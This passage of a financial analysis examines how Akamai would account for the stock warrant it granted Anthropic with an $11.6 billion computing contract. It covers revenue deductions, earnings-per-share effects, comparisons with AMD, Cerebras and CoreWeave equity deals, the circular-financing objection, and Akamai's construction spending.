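Fair value here leaves out the chance that the customer will miss a vesting condition, as RSM's *FASB issues guidance on share-based consideration issued to a customer* explains. Akamai therefore values each tranche as if it were certain to vest, and decides separately whether to count it.

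Choosing the grant-date share price also takes judgment. If the stock was still at the $105.63 that an Akamai executive received three days earlier, the first tranche was worth about $154 million. But that price did not reflect the unannounced contract. In 2021, Securities and Exchange Commission staff told companies to consider adjusting the share price when they grant stock awards shortly before releasing important news. The guidance was mainly about executives' pay, but it concerns awards under Topic 718. At the after-hours price on September 24, the first tranche would be worth $212 million.

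Akamai had not disclosed a value for the warrant by September 26, according to *What the Next Billion Costs* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The first quarterly report to cover the warrant is the 10-Q for the three months to September 30, whose notes should show any recorded value, the assumptions behind it and any expected reduction in revenue. Wallace's summary of the November results call gives none of these. The dollar amounts here are therefore estimates, not Akamai's figures.

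The warrant's classification as equity or a liability determines whether later changes in the share price affect Akamai's profits. A warrant for a fixed number of shares at a fixed price normally counts as equity, and the company does not revalue it after the grant date. The reported terms fit that description, although a clause that could force Akamai to pay cash might change the classification. If the warrant were a liability, Akamai would revalue it every quarter and include the changes in its profits but not in its revenue.

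Under equity classification, Akamai would deduct the same grant-date amount whether Anthropic made a large gain or let the warrant expire, so the deduction will not match the warrant's eventual cost to Akamai's shareholders.

### Deciding which tranches to count

Until recently, the code was unclear about awards that vest when a customer buys enough. Deloitte traces the FASB's second update to a request that pointed out inconsistent practice. Some companies treated a purchase target as a performance condition, so they counted the award only if the customer would probably reach the target. Others treated it as a service condition, which normally requires the recipient to keep working for or supplying the company for a set time. Until the customer lost the award, these companies could choose to assume that all of it would vest.

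That choice could hold back revenue for years. For example, a supplier might promise a customer $10 million of stock for buying $100 million of goods over two years. If the customer bought only $20 million in the first year and nobody expected it to reach the target, the supplier could still have deducted 10% from every sale, reported $18 million for the year, and restored the other $2 million only after the customer missed the target. KPMG's *Share-based consideration payable to a customer* (2025) notes that such delays may not reflect the economics of the deal.

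The FASB's 2025 update, ASU 2025-04, classifies purchase targets as performance conditions. The supplier in the example would now report the full $20 million in the first year. Companies must also now estimate from the start how many awards with a service condition will be forfeited.

Under the new rules, suppliers reduce revenue only for awards that will probably vest, according to Grant Thornton's *FASB clarifies accounting for share-based consideration*. If Akamai thought the first tranche had a 90% chance of vesting and a later one had a 30% chance, it would deduct the full value of the first and nothing for the later one.

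ASC 606 usually lets a company include an uncertain amount in revenue only if it will probably not have to reverse much of it later. That test could have led Akamai to deduct from revenue for warrant tranches that might never vest. BDO's *Share-based Consideration Payable to a Customer* and RSM both explain that the update rules out this test for stock awards to customers. BDO adds that companies must now judge which conditions will probably be met.

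Akamai's first tranche looks easy to judge as probable, because it needs one payment under a signed order, and a company cannot normally start recording revenue from a contract unless it expects the customer to pay. The later tranches need new orders on terms that Akamai and Anthropic have not agreed, so Akamai would have trouble calling them probable today. If Anthropic later placed a $3 billion order, Akamai would start deducting the value of the tranche tied to it, most naturally from that order's revenue.

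A clawback clause slightly complicates the first tranche. If Anthropic fails to pay everything due under its agreements, Akamai can take back the related tranches, Cape Fear Advisors reports. It can do so even after Anthropic has exercised the warrant and the preferred shares have become common stock. Akamai has to wait if Anthropic disputes the bill in good faith. Anthropic also has a period to pay after written notice, but the length of that period is redacted in the public version of the agreement.

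Cape Fear Advisors concludes that the warrant is a pricing term with a performance condition, "not a grant made at signing". That describes the economics fairly, since Anthropic has to keep paying to be sure of its shares. In accounting, however, the grant date can come long before the recipient has earned anything. Topic 718 also generally leaves clawbacks out of an award's initial value, and companies record them if they happen.

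The 2025 update becomes mandatory for financial years beginning after December 15, 2026, according to Crowe's *FASB ASU Addresses Share-Based Payments to Customers*. Akamai's financial year is the calendar year, so it must apply the update from January 1, 2027. Companies may adopt it earlier, and readers can check the third-quarter 10-Q to see whether Akamai did. Early adoption should make little difference to this contract, because Akamai expects to begin service in late 2027 and has little or no revenue from the September orders to reduce before then.

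### How much revenue Akamai would lose

If Akamai values the first tranche at $166 million, or 1.43% of the contract's value, and counts no other tranches, it would spread the deduction over the revenue from the contract and record $98.57 for every $100 that Anthropic owed for computing. If it delivered $200 million of computing in the first few months, it would deduct about $2.9 million. In an average year, it would deduct $23.7 million from $1.657 billion, leaving revenue of about $1.633 billion. Anthropic would still pay the full amount in cash.

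The deduction reduces profit by a larger percentage than revenue, because it leaves Akamai's costs unchanged. Wallace reports that Akamai's management expects a 30% operating margin on its large cloud contracts once they run at full capacity. At that margin, the Anthropic contract would produce about $497 million of operating profit in an average year.

| Assumed value of the first tranche | Reduction in contract revenue | Average reduction per year | Share of the contract's operating profit |
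|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.9% | $14 million | 2.9% |
| $166 million | 1.4% | $24 million | 4.8% |
| $212 million | 1.8% | $30 million | 6.1% |
| $300 million | 2.6% | $43 million | 8.6% |

The 30% is a non-GAAP figure, which leaves out some costs that standard accounting includes, such as employee stock awards. Management may also have left out the warrant, so the last column is only a rough guide.

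Akamai would have to give Anthropic the whole first tranche near the start of service but would deduct its value over about seven years. It would normally carry the value not yet deducted on its balance sheet as an asset, much like a prepaid expense. Cape Fear Advisors describes another supplier that gave its customer $350 million in equity and still had $349 million left to deduct nine months later.

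After two average years, Akamai would have about $119 million of that asset left to deduct. If Anthropic then ended the contract early because of a serious outage, Akamai would probably have to write off the remainder at once. The clawback might not offset the loss, since it covers unpaid bills and not outages.

### Earnings per share before any exercise

Companies report both basic and diluted earnings per share. The basic figure is profit divided by the average number of shares outstanding. The diluted figure also includes shares the company might have to issue, so the warrant can lower it years before Anthropic buys any shares.

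Akamai adds shares from the 7.74 million-share warrant to its diluted share count only for tranches that have met their vesting conditions by the end of the quarter, and so far none has. For a vested tranche, it uses the treasury stock method, which in its simplest form assumes that Anthropic exercises the tranche and that Akamai spends the proceeds on buying back its own shares at the quarter's average price.

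If the first tranche had vested and the stock averaged $150, Akamai would issue 3.10 million shares and collect $345 million. That would buy 2.30 million shares at $150, so Akamai would add the remaining 0.80 million to its share count. If the average were below $111.33, it would add none. Wallace puts the stock's average over the 50 days to November 5 at $102.11, so even a fully vested warrant would have added no shares at that price.

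Akamai earned $117.1 million in the third quarter, or $0.77 a share, according to dpa-AFX's *Akamai Technologies Inc Profit Drops In Q3* (2026). Those figures imply about 152 million diluted shares, roughly 8 million more than Akamai had outstanding in June. Its convertible notes and employee stock awards probably explain most of the difference. The table applies the treasury stock method to that quarter's profit.

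| Average share price | Shares added, first tranche | Earnings per share | Shares added, whole warrant | Earnings per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $111.33 or less | None | $0.770 | None | $0.770 |
| $150 | 0.80 million | $0.766 | 2.00 million | $0.760 |
| $200 | 1.37 million | $0.763 | 3.43 million | $0.753 |

The revenue deduction would reduce earnings per share more than the extra shares would. A deduction of $24 million a year would lower quarterly earnings by about 4 cents a share before tax, compared with less than half a cent from adding the first tranche's shares at $150. The deduction would also apply when the stock was below the exercise price.

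### Anthropic's side

If Anthropic follows US accounting standards, it would treat the warrant as a discount. A customer that receives something from a supplier generally deducts its value from the cost of what it buys, unless it gave the supplier a distinct good or service in return. At a value of $166 million, the first tranche would lower Anthropic's reported computing costs by about $24 million in an average year. The standards leave more room for judgment about when to start recording the discount, and Anthropic may have little to record before its first payment.

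Once the first tranche has vested, Anthropic would also own a financial asset whose value moves with Akamai's stock. Cape Fear Advisors points out that when a company holds equity in a business partner, changes in the equity's value generally pass through income in the quarter they occur. If the tranche had already vested this autumn, its formula value would have fallen from $212 million on the evening of September 24 to $90 million on November 5, and Anthropic would have reported a loss of about $122 million. Akamai would have recorded no matching gain, because the warrant is classified as equity.

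## How other AI computing deals use equity

Before Akamai gave Anthropic its warrant, three other suppliers, CoreWeave, AMD and Cerebras, had given stock or warrants to AI customers seven times between March 2025 and June 2026. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has instead bought stock in several of its customers.

Companies that receive equity in these deals give different things in return. AMD's customers earn its shares by buying chips. Google received warrants in data center companies for guaranteeing a tenant's rent. Nvidia pays cash for its customers' shares, and the customers can spend that cash on Nvidia's chips.

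### AMD's penny warrants

On October 5, 2025, the chip designer AMD, whose Instinct GPUs compete with Nvidia's, issued a warrant to OpenAI. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), the warrant covers up to 160 million common shares at $0.01 each. AMD then had 1.62 billion shares and a market value of $267 billion, or about $165 a share (DealStreetAsia's *OpenAI offered 10% stake in AMD after AI chip supply deal*). OpenAI could eventually pay $1.6 million for stock that was worth about $26 billion before the announcement.

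The "10% stake" in the headlines is the 160 million shares as a percentage of AMD's existing shares. OpenAI would own about 9% once the new shares are included in the total.

AMD and OpenAI measure the purchases by the electric power the chips draw, in gigawatts. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI made a binding commitment to buy the first gigawatt, and the first tranche vests after AMD delivers it. The whole warrant vests only if OpenAI buys six gigawatts. Purchases through approved third parties also count, so a cloud company could presumably buy the chips and rent them to OpenAI.

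AMD's share price also has to reach a series of targets, rising to $600 for the final tranche. Even after a tranche vests, OpenAI must meet technical and commercial conditions before it can exercise it. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told investors that these conditions were meant to help OpenAI's use of the chips succeed, according to Futuriom's *AMD Expands Market With OpenAI Deal* (2025). AMD redacted the full vesting schedule, so outsiders know only the first and last steps.

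AMD's stock would have to rise by about 29% a year to get from $165 to $600 before the warrant expires in October 2030. At that price, the company would be worth more than $1 trillion, and 160 million of its shares would be worth $96 billion.

If AMD's stock peaked at $599, OpenAI would get nothing from the final tranche of its warrant, but at $600 it could buy all the shares in that tranche for a cent each. Anthropic's gain grows steadily as Akamai's stock rises above the exercise price of $111.33. Even if the stock reached twice that price, Anthropic would gain only half the market price of each share, while OpenAI gains almost the full market price of any AMD share it can buy.

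The penny price also means that AMD will collect almost nothing, however OpenAI exercises the warrant. OpenAI may pay cash or use a net exercise, which follows this formula:

X = Y × (A − B) / A

Here Y is the number of shares for which OpenAI exercises the warrant, A is the share price, B is the exercise price and X is the number of shares OpenAI receives. At a share price of $600, exercising the warrant for all 160 million shares would give OpenAI 159,997,333, so it would give up fewer than 2,700 shares to avoid paying the exercise price in cash.

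If AMD ends the supply agreement early because of OpenAI's conduct, it cancels the part of the warrant that OpenAI cannot yet exercise and automatically exercises the rest on OpenAI's behalf. After exercise, OpenAI would hold ordinary common stock, without the voting limit that Akamai placed on its Series B shares.

OpenAI's AMD holding could become large enough to bring OpenAI under the Investment Company Act, the US law that regulates mutual funds and other companies that mainly own securities. If OpenAI's lawyers could not rule this out, OpenAI could transfer the warrant or shares to other investors.

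AMD gave Meta nearly the same terms less than five months later. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026) describes a warrant issued on February 23 for another 160 million shares at a penny each. It vests fully at six gigawatts and has a final share-price target of $600. Meta committed to the first gigawatt, and its warrant expires in February 2031. If both customers earned and exercised their full warrants, they would together own about 16% of AMD, based on its October 2025 share count.

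Fortune (2026) puts Meta's purchases at up to $100 billion, or about $17 billion per gigawatt. That fits the forecast by AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, of "significant double-digit billions of dollars per gigawatt", quoted by MarketBeat. The AMD stock covered by Meta's warrant would be worth 26% of $100 billion at $165 a share, and nearly the full $100 billion at $600.

AMD's other shareholders would own a smaller percentage of the company, but a rise in the share price from $165 to $600 would add about $700 billion to the value of the 1.62 billion shares that existed before the deals. The price targets protect these shareholders from giving away the full warrant while the stock stagnates, but the targets are not evidence that they needed to give away so much.

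### Cerebras and its four warrants

Cerebras makes an AI chip the size of a dinner plate, and sells and rents out computers built around it. In December 2025, OpenAI committed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from the company, with an option on another 1,250 by the end of 2030. Cerebras (2026) values the deal at more than $20 billion in the prospectus for its May stock market listing.

OpenAI also received a warrant for 33.4 million shares at $0.00001 each, or about $334 for the whole lot. If it earned all of them, it would own about 13% of Cerebras, based on the share count after the listing. They vest as follows:

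- About 13% vested in January 2026, when OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion.
- About 17% vest once Cerebras's market value exceeds $40 billion, using a 30-day average share price, or once OpenAI has made certain payments, whichever happens first.
- The other 70% vest in steps on the delivery dates for computing capacity, and the last of them only if OpenAI takes the full two gigawatts.

The market-value condition can only help OpenAI, because OpenAI can also earn the same shares through the payments. The condition was also easy to meet by the time of the listing, when Cerebras was worth about $41 billion at the offering price of $185. AMD's price targets, by contrast, can keep OpenAI from earning shares even after it has bought the chips.

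OpenAI's $1 billion loan helps Cerebras build the capacity that OpenAI has ordered. The loan carries 6% interest and matures by the end of 2032, and Cerebras may repay it in computing. By March 31, Cerebras had repaid $21.7 million that way, according to its first-quarter report (2026). The shares that vested on the loan were worth about $366 million at their grant-date value of $82.02 each. That would be an unusually large fee for a $1 billion loan alone, so the shares were probably also a reward for signing the larger contract.

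The shares carry no voting rights while OpenAI holds them, but they normally convert to voting stock when OpenAI sells them. Akamai gave its Series B stock the same feature nine months later.

Cerebras gave even more generous terms to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, in what was close to a gift of stock. In December 2025 and April 2026, it issued G42 two warrants to buy a total of 3.5 million shares at a penny each. Both vested immediately, with no future purchases required, and G42 exercised each within about a month. Together, the warrants were worth about $302 million when issued.

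In June 2026, Cerebras issued Amazon's cloud business the warrant most similar to Akamai's. It lasts seven years and covers 2.7 million Cerebras shares at $100 each, so Amazon would pay $270 million to exercise it in full. A tenth of the shares vested immediately. The rest vest as Amazon's payments to Cerebras pass set thresholds over the first five years.

Amazon's warrant has an exercise price of $100, which is more than nominal but well below the $185 at which Cerebras had sold stock to the public a month earlier. At $185, the warrant had an intrinsic value of about $229 million, counting unvested shares. Anthropic's warrant had no intrinsic value at the start because its exercise price was close to the market price.

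Amazon was using such warrants before the AI boom. In 2017, Plug Power, which makes fuel cells for forklifts, gave Amazon a warrant for about 55 million shares. The shares vested as Amazon spent up to $600 million on Plug Power's products. Such warrants suit a customer whose orders are large enough to raise the supplier's value, because they give the customer part of that increase.

### CoreWeave's shares for OpenAI

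CoreWeave rents out computing on AI chips, mostly Nvidia's. Its March 2025 contract with OpenAI was worth up to $11.9 billion, almost the same as Akamai's with Anthropic, but over five years instead of seven. CoreWeave also gave OpenAI $350 million of its stock.

OpenAI got CoreWeave stock as part of its deal to buy computing from the company. BusinessWorld's *CoreWeave inks $11.9 billion contract with OpenAI ahead of IPO* (2025) reports that CoreWeave would receive no money for the shares, although CoreWeave's (2025) announcement that "OpenAI will also invest $350M in CoreWeave" suggests that OpenAI paid for them.

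CoreWeave issued the shares when it listed on the stock market later that month at $40 a share. Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused cloud computing provider CoreWeave prices downsized IPO at $40* (2025) notes that the company had hoped for $47 to $55. At $40, $350 million came to 8.75 million shares, compared with about 6.4 million at $55. Because CoreWeave had promised a dollar amount, the lower price diluted its other shareholders more. Akamai promised a fixed number of shares, so its other shareholders know the maximum dilution from the start.

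OpenAI's CoreWeave stock was worth 2.9% of the contract, about twice the 1.4% that the formula gives for the first tranche of Akamai's warrant. The stock was also safer, because it would still have been worth $175 million if CoreWeave's shares had fallen by half. After a similar fall in Akamai's shares, the value of Anthropic's warrant would depend entirely on the chance that they recover before 2033.

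### The terms side by side

The stakes in the table include the new shares, and each row assumes that the supplier issues no others.

| Supplier and customer | Stake | Exercise price | What the customer must do | Share-price condition | Votes after exercise | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akamai, Anthropic | 5.1% | $111.33 | Make a first payment, then commit to further orders | None | None while Anthropic holds the shares | $11.6 billion committed, up to $9 billion more |
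| AMD, OpenAI | About 9% | $0.01 | Buy up to 6 gigawatts of chips | Targets rising to $600 | Yes | 1 gigawatt committed, 5 more possible |
| AMD, Meta | About 9% | $0.01 | Buy up to 6 gigawatts of chips | Targets rising to $600 | Yes | 1 gigawatt committed; up to $100 billion in all |
| Cerebras, OpenAI | About 13% | $0.00001 | Lend $1 billion and take up to 2 gigawatts | $40 billion market value or certain payments, for 17% of the shares | None while OpenAI holds the shares | 0.75 gigawatts committed; more than $20 billion |
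| Cerebras, Amazon | About 1% | $100 | Reach payment thresholds within five years | None | None while Amazon holds the shares | Not disclosed |
| CoreWeave, OpenAI | 8.75 million shares | None | Sign the contract | None | Not reported | Up to $11.9 billion |

Akamai's warrant is the only one in the table with an exercise price set at a recent market average. Anthropic therefore profits only if Akamai's stock rises, so Akamai had less need for a share-price target like AMD's. OpenAI, by contrast, makes billions of dollars from its Cerebras warrant even if Cerebras's stock stays flat.

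Akamai was more generous on timing. Its later tranches vest when Anthropic signs an order, whereas AMD's customers have to wait for chips and Amazon has to pay most of its bills before theirs vest. Akamai's right to take shares back over unpaid bills partly offsets this.

AMD had already given a customer a warrant to buy its stock a year before Akamai did. AMD's warrant covered $26 billion of stock, compared with about $860 million under Akamai's. ABI Research, an industry analysis firm, had already contrasted AMD's approach with Nvidia's when Meta's deal came out. Akamai's warrant differed from AMD's by charging the customer roughly the market price for the shares.

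### Stock for a guarantee

Companies that build data centers usually borrow heavily, and lenders want to know that the tenant will still be paying rent in ten years. A young AI company with little profit cannot offer much assurance. A richer company can promise to pay the rent if the tenant does not, and may ask the data center's owner for stock in return.

In August 2025, TeraWulf announced that Google would back $1.8 billion of lease obligations owed by Fluidstack, an AI cloud company renting space at TeraWulf's site in New York State. In return, Google received warrants for about 41 million TeraWulf shares, roughly 8% of the company. Later that month, Google raised its backing to $3.2 billion and its potential stake to 14%. TeraWulf is also leasing a Kentucky data center to Anthropic.

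A guarantee like this can be valuable even if Google never has to pay. For example, if it lowered the interest rate on a $1 billion construction loan from 12% to 8%, the borrower would save $40 million a year. The risk to Google is that Fluidstack stops paying rent. Google could then owe billions of dollars at a time when TeraWulf's stock would probably be falling too.

Anthropic has to pay for its own computing but is not responsible for Akamai's other debts. In OpenAI's deal with Cerebras, by contrast, part of the warrant vested in return for a loan to Cerebras.

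### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Nvidia has paid cash for stock in CoreWeave. It reportedly bought $250 million of the shares in CoreWeave's 2025 listing, according to Renaissance Capital. It later bought another 22.9 million shares for $2 billion, or about $87 each, according to Davis Polk's *CoreWeave $2 billion equity raise and collaboration framework with NVIDIA*.

Alongside that purchase, the companies agreed on a plan for CoreWeave to build more than five gigawatts of data centers by 2030 using Nvidia's technology. CoreWeave would use Nvidia's financial strength to obtain land, power and buildings sooner. Some of Nvidia's $2 billion could therefore help pay for data centers that CoreWeave would fill with Nvidia chips.

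Nvidia announced a much larger plan with OpenAI in September 2025. Under a letter of intent, Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. A letter of intent does not usually oblige either side to complete the deal.

Anthropic has also taken investment from its suppliers. Amazon and Google both supply it with cloud computing and chips. Amazon had invested $8 billion in the company by the end of 2024, and Google had also invested billions. In November 2025, Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion. At the same time, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, which would run on Nvidia's chips.

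Each of these investors gave or promised its customer cash in exchange for stock. Akamai gave Anthropic no cash, only a right to buy Akamai stock, so the deal affects Anthropic's ability to pay quite differently.

### The circular-financing objection

In circular financing, a supplier's money or stock helps fund a customer's purchases from that supplier. The standard cautionary example is the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to young telephone companies, which spent it on the makers' equipment. The makers reported growing sales, but many of the customers failed after 2000 and could not repay the loans.

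Applied to AI, the objection has three premises:

1. The supplier's support lets customers order more than they could otherwise afford, so demand looks stronger than it is.
2. The customer pays less than the announced price, because it gets some of its money back as stock or investment.
3. The companies become so entangled that one failure would cause losses at several of them.

For Akamai's deal, the money moves as follows.

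| Payment | From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing services | Anthropic | Akamai | $11.6 billion over seven years |
| Servers and other capital expenditure | Akamai | Its own suppliers | About $5.5 billion |
| Exercise of the first tranche | Anthropic | Akamai | $345 million, if Anthropic chooses |
| Exercise of the later tranches | Anthropic | Akamai | $517 million, if they vest and Anthropic chooses |
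| Sale of the shares | Stock market investors | Anthropic | Depends on the share price |

No row shows cash going from Akamai to Anthropic. Akamai gives up potential share value instead.

#### Does the stock create demand?

The warrant can help Anthropic pay its bills only if Anthropic exercises it and sells the shares at a profit. Even with Akamai's stock at $200, the gain on the first tranche would cover only 2.4% of the $11.6 billion contract, and Anthropic probably could not collect it before service began.

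Anthropic's May order came without a warrant, so Anthropic wanted Akamai's capacity before Akamai offered any stock. The warrant therefore cannot have created that demand, but it may have made the September order larger or brought it to Akamai instead of a competitor.

AMD's warrants could provide far more money. Nobody outside the deal knows how large the first tranche is, but if it contains a sixth of the shares, OpenAI could sell those shares at $165 each for about $4.4 billion. That would cover roughly a quarter of the next gigawatt at Meta's price of about $17 billion. The cash would come from the buyers of the shares rather than from AMD, and AMD's existing shareholders would be diluted.

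According to the warrant, AMD intended it as "a material inducement for OpenAI to enter into the Supply Agreement". That supports part of the objection, since OpenAI might have bought fewer AMD chips without the warrant. But AMD was competing with a much larger rival, and OpenAI could have spent the same money on Nvidia's chips. A discount that moves an order from one supplier to another doesn't create demand, because the industry's total sales stay about the same.

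Nvidia's investments fit the first premise best, because they give customers cash before they have earned it from anyone else. But an investment does not prove that the demand is false. A profitable supplier may reasonably finance a customer that will later earn enough to cover its costs, as carmakers do when they lend to car buyers. The risk is that the customer never earns enough, which depends on how much people will pay for AI services.

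Some of the money Anthropic pays Akamai may come from Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Nvidia, which have invested in Anthropic. If those investors withdrew their support, Anthropic might struggle to meet its commitments. Any supplier to Anthropic would face this risk, with or without a warrant.

#### Does it hide the price?

When a supplier gives a customer stock, the announced size of the deal overstates to some extent what the customer will really pay. AMD and OpenAI, for example, agreed to treat their warrant as a "sales discount or allowance" for tax purposes. Akamai's announced $11.6 billion overstates what Anthropic will really pay by about $166 million, if the formula value of the warrant is right.

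Accounting rules make part of the discount visible by requiring the supplier to deduct it from revenue. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Cerebras deducted $36.4 million for customer warrants in the third quarter of 2026, leaving revenue of $210.8 million. The deduction was nearly 15% of the about $247 million Cerebras would have reported without the warrants, compared with an estimated 1.4% for Akamai's contract with Anthropic.

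But the deduction from revenue can be much smaller than the value the customer eventually receives, because the supplier normally fixes the deduction on the grant date. Cerebras valued OpenAI's warrant at $82.02 a share, or $2.7 billion. At the listing price less than five months later, the same shares were worth $6.2 billion. The extra $3.5 billion will not reduce Cerebras's reported revenue, although its shareholders bear the cost.

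Share-price targets widen the gap because, unlike purchase targets, they lower the fair value itself. The supplier has to allow for the chance that the stock never reaches the target. Cerebras did this for stock awards to its two top executives, which vest when the company's market value reaches $75 billion, $150 billion and $250 billion. It simulated many possible paths for its share price and valued the awards at $46 to $73 a share, when an ordinary share was worth $82 to $90. By the same logic, AMD's deductions for a tranche that vests at a share price of $600 could be a small fraction of what the shares are worth by then.

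Redactions make it even harder to work out what AMD's customers pay for a chip. An outsider would need the vesting schedule, all the price targets and the price of the chips. Akamai's deal is easier to check because the company has published the number of shares in each tranche, the exercise price and the size of the contract.

#### Does it spread the losses?

Warrants are less risky for a supplier than investments. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in a customer that then fails, Nvidia loses the investment as well as future orders. If one of AMD's customers failed, AMD would lose the orders but could cancel the unvested shares, so its other shareholders would avoid that dilution.

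The customer takes on more risk because its assets now include its supplier's stock. If AMD's next chip disappointed, OpenAI could run short of computing while its AMD warrant lost value. Anthropic's risk with Akamai is much smaller, since it has paid nothing for its warrant and would lose at most a few hundred million dollars of value.

Stock can also amplify the effects of good and bad news. Fortune reports that AMD's shares rose more than 9% before the market opened on the day of the Meta announcement. A rise like that brings the stock closer to the price targets at which OpenAI and Meta earn their shares. If either customer cancelled an order, the stock would move further from the targets for both.

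AMD's executives argue that shared ownership is a benefit. Hu said AMD designed Meta's warrant to align the companies' incentives. AMD also expects the deal to raise its adjusted earnings per share, which exclude some costs. ABI Research also sees an advantage in closer cooperation on software and future products, with Meta and OpenAI gaining some influence over AMD's plans.

However, equity only partly aligns the customer's incentives with the supplier's. If OpenAI owned 9% of AMD and paid it an extra $1 billion for chips, OpenAI's share of that money would be worth only about $90 million before tax. Anthropic would recover only about $50 million of an extra $1 billion paid to Akamai. Both customers would still want low prices and would leave for a much better supplier. Customer and supplier have a stronger shared interest in the supplier's technical success, which also raises its stock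 price.

The third premise is strongest for the contracts themselves. OpenAI is the customer in three of the six deals in the comparison table, so its failure would hurt AMD, Cerebras and CoreWeave at the same time even if none of them had given it stock. If Anthropic stopped paying Akamai, Akamai's main loss would come from the $5.5 billion it expects to spend on capacity. The warrant would add almost nothing to that loss, since Anthropic would be unlikely to earn any more of it.

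## What the warrant means for Akamai

Akamai won Anthropic's $1.8 billion order in May without giving up any stock. In September it gave Anthropic a warrant. The first tranche is worth about $166 million by the standard formula, and roughly $250 million more would follow if Anthropic places all $9 billion of further orders. Those sums are modest for an $11.6 billion contract. Akamai's shareholders have much more at stake in the construction, which has to come before most of the revenue.

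### What Akamai got for its stock

Leighton said publicly that Akamai granted the warrant, its first in a cloud contract, to bring the two companies closer. Riley reports that when Leighton explained why Anthropic had picked Akamai, he credited Akamai's ability to build and run AI infrastructure at scale, its expanding footprint and its years of work for very large companies. He didn't mention the warrant in that explanation.

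Both explanations could be true, but Akamai had never put a warrant in a cloud contract before, so it probably didn't volunteer this one. AMD, Cerebras and CoreWeave had all given equity to AI customers by then, and Anthropic, with $11.6 billion to spend, could have asked for similar treatment. This is a guess, since neither company has described the negotiations.

Anthropic seems to have negotiated a good price as well. Akamai's chief financial officer, Ed McGowan, told investors in November that returns on other large deals in the pipeline are in many cases significantly higher. *What Akamai Technologies (AKAM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Lincoln, 2026) explains that those customers want less capacity or a shorter commitment. So Akamai appears to have given Anthropic a warrant on top of a volume discount.

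The 60% of the warrant that depends on expansion is harder to judge. McGowan said Akamai's revenue outlook for 2028 assumes no orders under the $9 billion option. If an expansion needed as much equipment per dollar as the original contract, each $3 billion order would require about $1.4 billion of capital expenditure, which Akamai might prefer to spend on its better-paying customers. But Akamai can refuse any expansion whose terms it dislikes, so these tranches cost it nothing unless it accepts an order.

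### Why not just charge less?

Instead of issuing the warrant, Akamai could have cut its price by 1.4%, which would also have been worth about $166 million over the contract. Its reported revenue would have been nearly the same, because accounting rules require it to deduct the warrant's value from revenue. But a price cut would reduce Akamai's cash by about $24 million in an average year, starting with the first bills in late 2027, when it will still be paying for servers. The warrant takes no cash from Akamai, and it brings in $345 million if Anthropic exercises the first tranche.

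Akamai's other shareholders pay for the warrant through dilution, and how much they pay depends on the share price when Anthropic exercises.

| Share price at exercise | Cost of the 1.4% price cut | Cost of the first tranche |
|---|---|---|
| $111.33 or less | $166 million | $0 |
| $150 | $166 million | $120 million |
| $200 | $166 million | $275 million |
| $300 | $166 million | $584 million |

Ignoring differences in timing, the warrant is cheaper than the price cut if the stock stays below about $165. That is almost exactly the past year's highest price, $165.45, which Wallace gives in the November results summary.

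These terms suit a company that is about to take on a large construction program. If the project goes badly and the stock stays low, the warrant costs nothing just when Akamai could least afford a discount. At $300 a share, the warrant would cost a lot, but Akamai would be worth about $43 billion and its shareholders could bear it. However, Akamai's security business could push the stock up on its own, and shareholders would then be paying Anthropic for a success it didn't contribute to.

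### Building before billing

The September coverage gives two figures of about $1.7 billion each, besides the $5.5 billion of capital expenditure for the initial commitment. One is an increase in Akamai's 2026 capital spending, to buy memory and other components early. The other is the value of the memory Akamai authorized Jabil to buy. KSL introduces the Jabil order with the word "separately", so a reader might add the two and get $3.4 billion.

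They are probably largely the same money. Jabil orders the memory, Akamai pays when it arrives, and the payment then counts as capital expenditure. In November, Akamai forecast fourth-quarter capital expenditure of $2.445 billion to $2.645 billion, including about $1.7 billion for memory and other critical components for Anthropic. That leaves at most $945 million for everything else, too little for a second $1.7 billion purchase this year.

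The overlap may not be exact, because the Jabil figure covers only memory and some of it could arrive in 2027. Both sums should still fall within the $5.5 billion. (A third $1.7 billion, the yearly revenue Akamai eventually expects from the contract, is a coincidence.)

Akamai is buying early because memory has become expensive. Kachwala reported for Reuters in May that a sharp rise in memory prices was hurting profits across the industry. Leighton said at the time that Akamai was well placed to get the components it needed. Lincoln reports that by November Akamai had contracted for all the data center space and power for the Anthropic deal and secured about 70% of the hardware, memory and other components.

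The contract includes a price adjustment for parts Akamai has not yet ordered, meant to protect Akamai's margins if costs rise, so Anthropic carries some of the risk of higher component prices. If memory prices fell, Akamai would have overpaid for the parts it has already bought. If Anthropic used one of its termination rights, Akamai would have to find another use for the equipment.

Spending runs well ahead of revenue:

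| Period | Capital expenditure on the contract | Revenue from the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About $1.7 billion | None |
| 2027 | Part of the remaining $3.8 billion | Roughly $150 million to $350 million |
| 2028 | Most or all of the rest | Rising to about $1.7 billion a year by December |

The 2027 revenue figure is an estimate. Akamai expects its whole cloud business to bring in $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion that year. The business brings in $436 million a year at its third-quarter pace, which might grow to $490 million. The three large contracts signed before September should add about $460 million in an average year, leaving $150 million to $350 million for Anthropic's new orders. McGowan expects only 25% to 30% of the year's cloud revenue in the first half, which fits a late start.

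Besides the 30% operating margin, Akamai gave an adjusted EBITDA margin of about 75% for the contracts it signed in 2026, once they are fully running. EBITDA means earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, so the 75% leaves out the cost of the servers, while the 30% accounts for it.

The gap between them is 45% of revenue, or $5.2 billion of the $11.6 billion, which is close to the $5.5 billion Akamai plans to spend. Akamai apparently expects the contract to pay for nearly all the equipment it requires, so it would not need a second customer for seven-year-old servers to make a profit. It does need the first customer to stay, because at a 75% margin Akamai would earn about $1.24 billion before tax in an average year and take almost four and a half years to recover the $5.5 billion.

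### What a delay would cost

Akamai also expects an after-tax internal rate of return of about 13% on these contracts. This is the yearly interest rate at which the money coming in would exactly repay the money spent. Delays would lower that return. In a simplified example, a company that spends $100 today and receives $22.60 at the end of each of the next seven years earns 13% a year. If every payment comes a year late, it earns only 10%.

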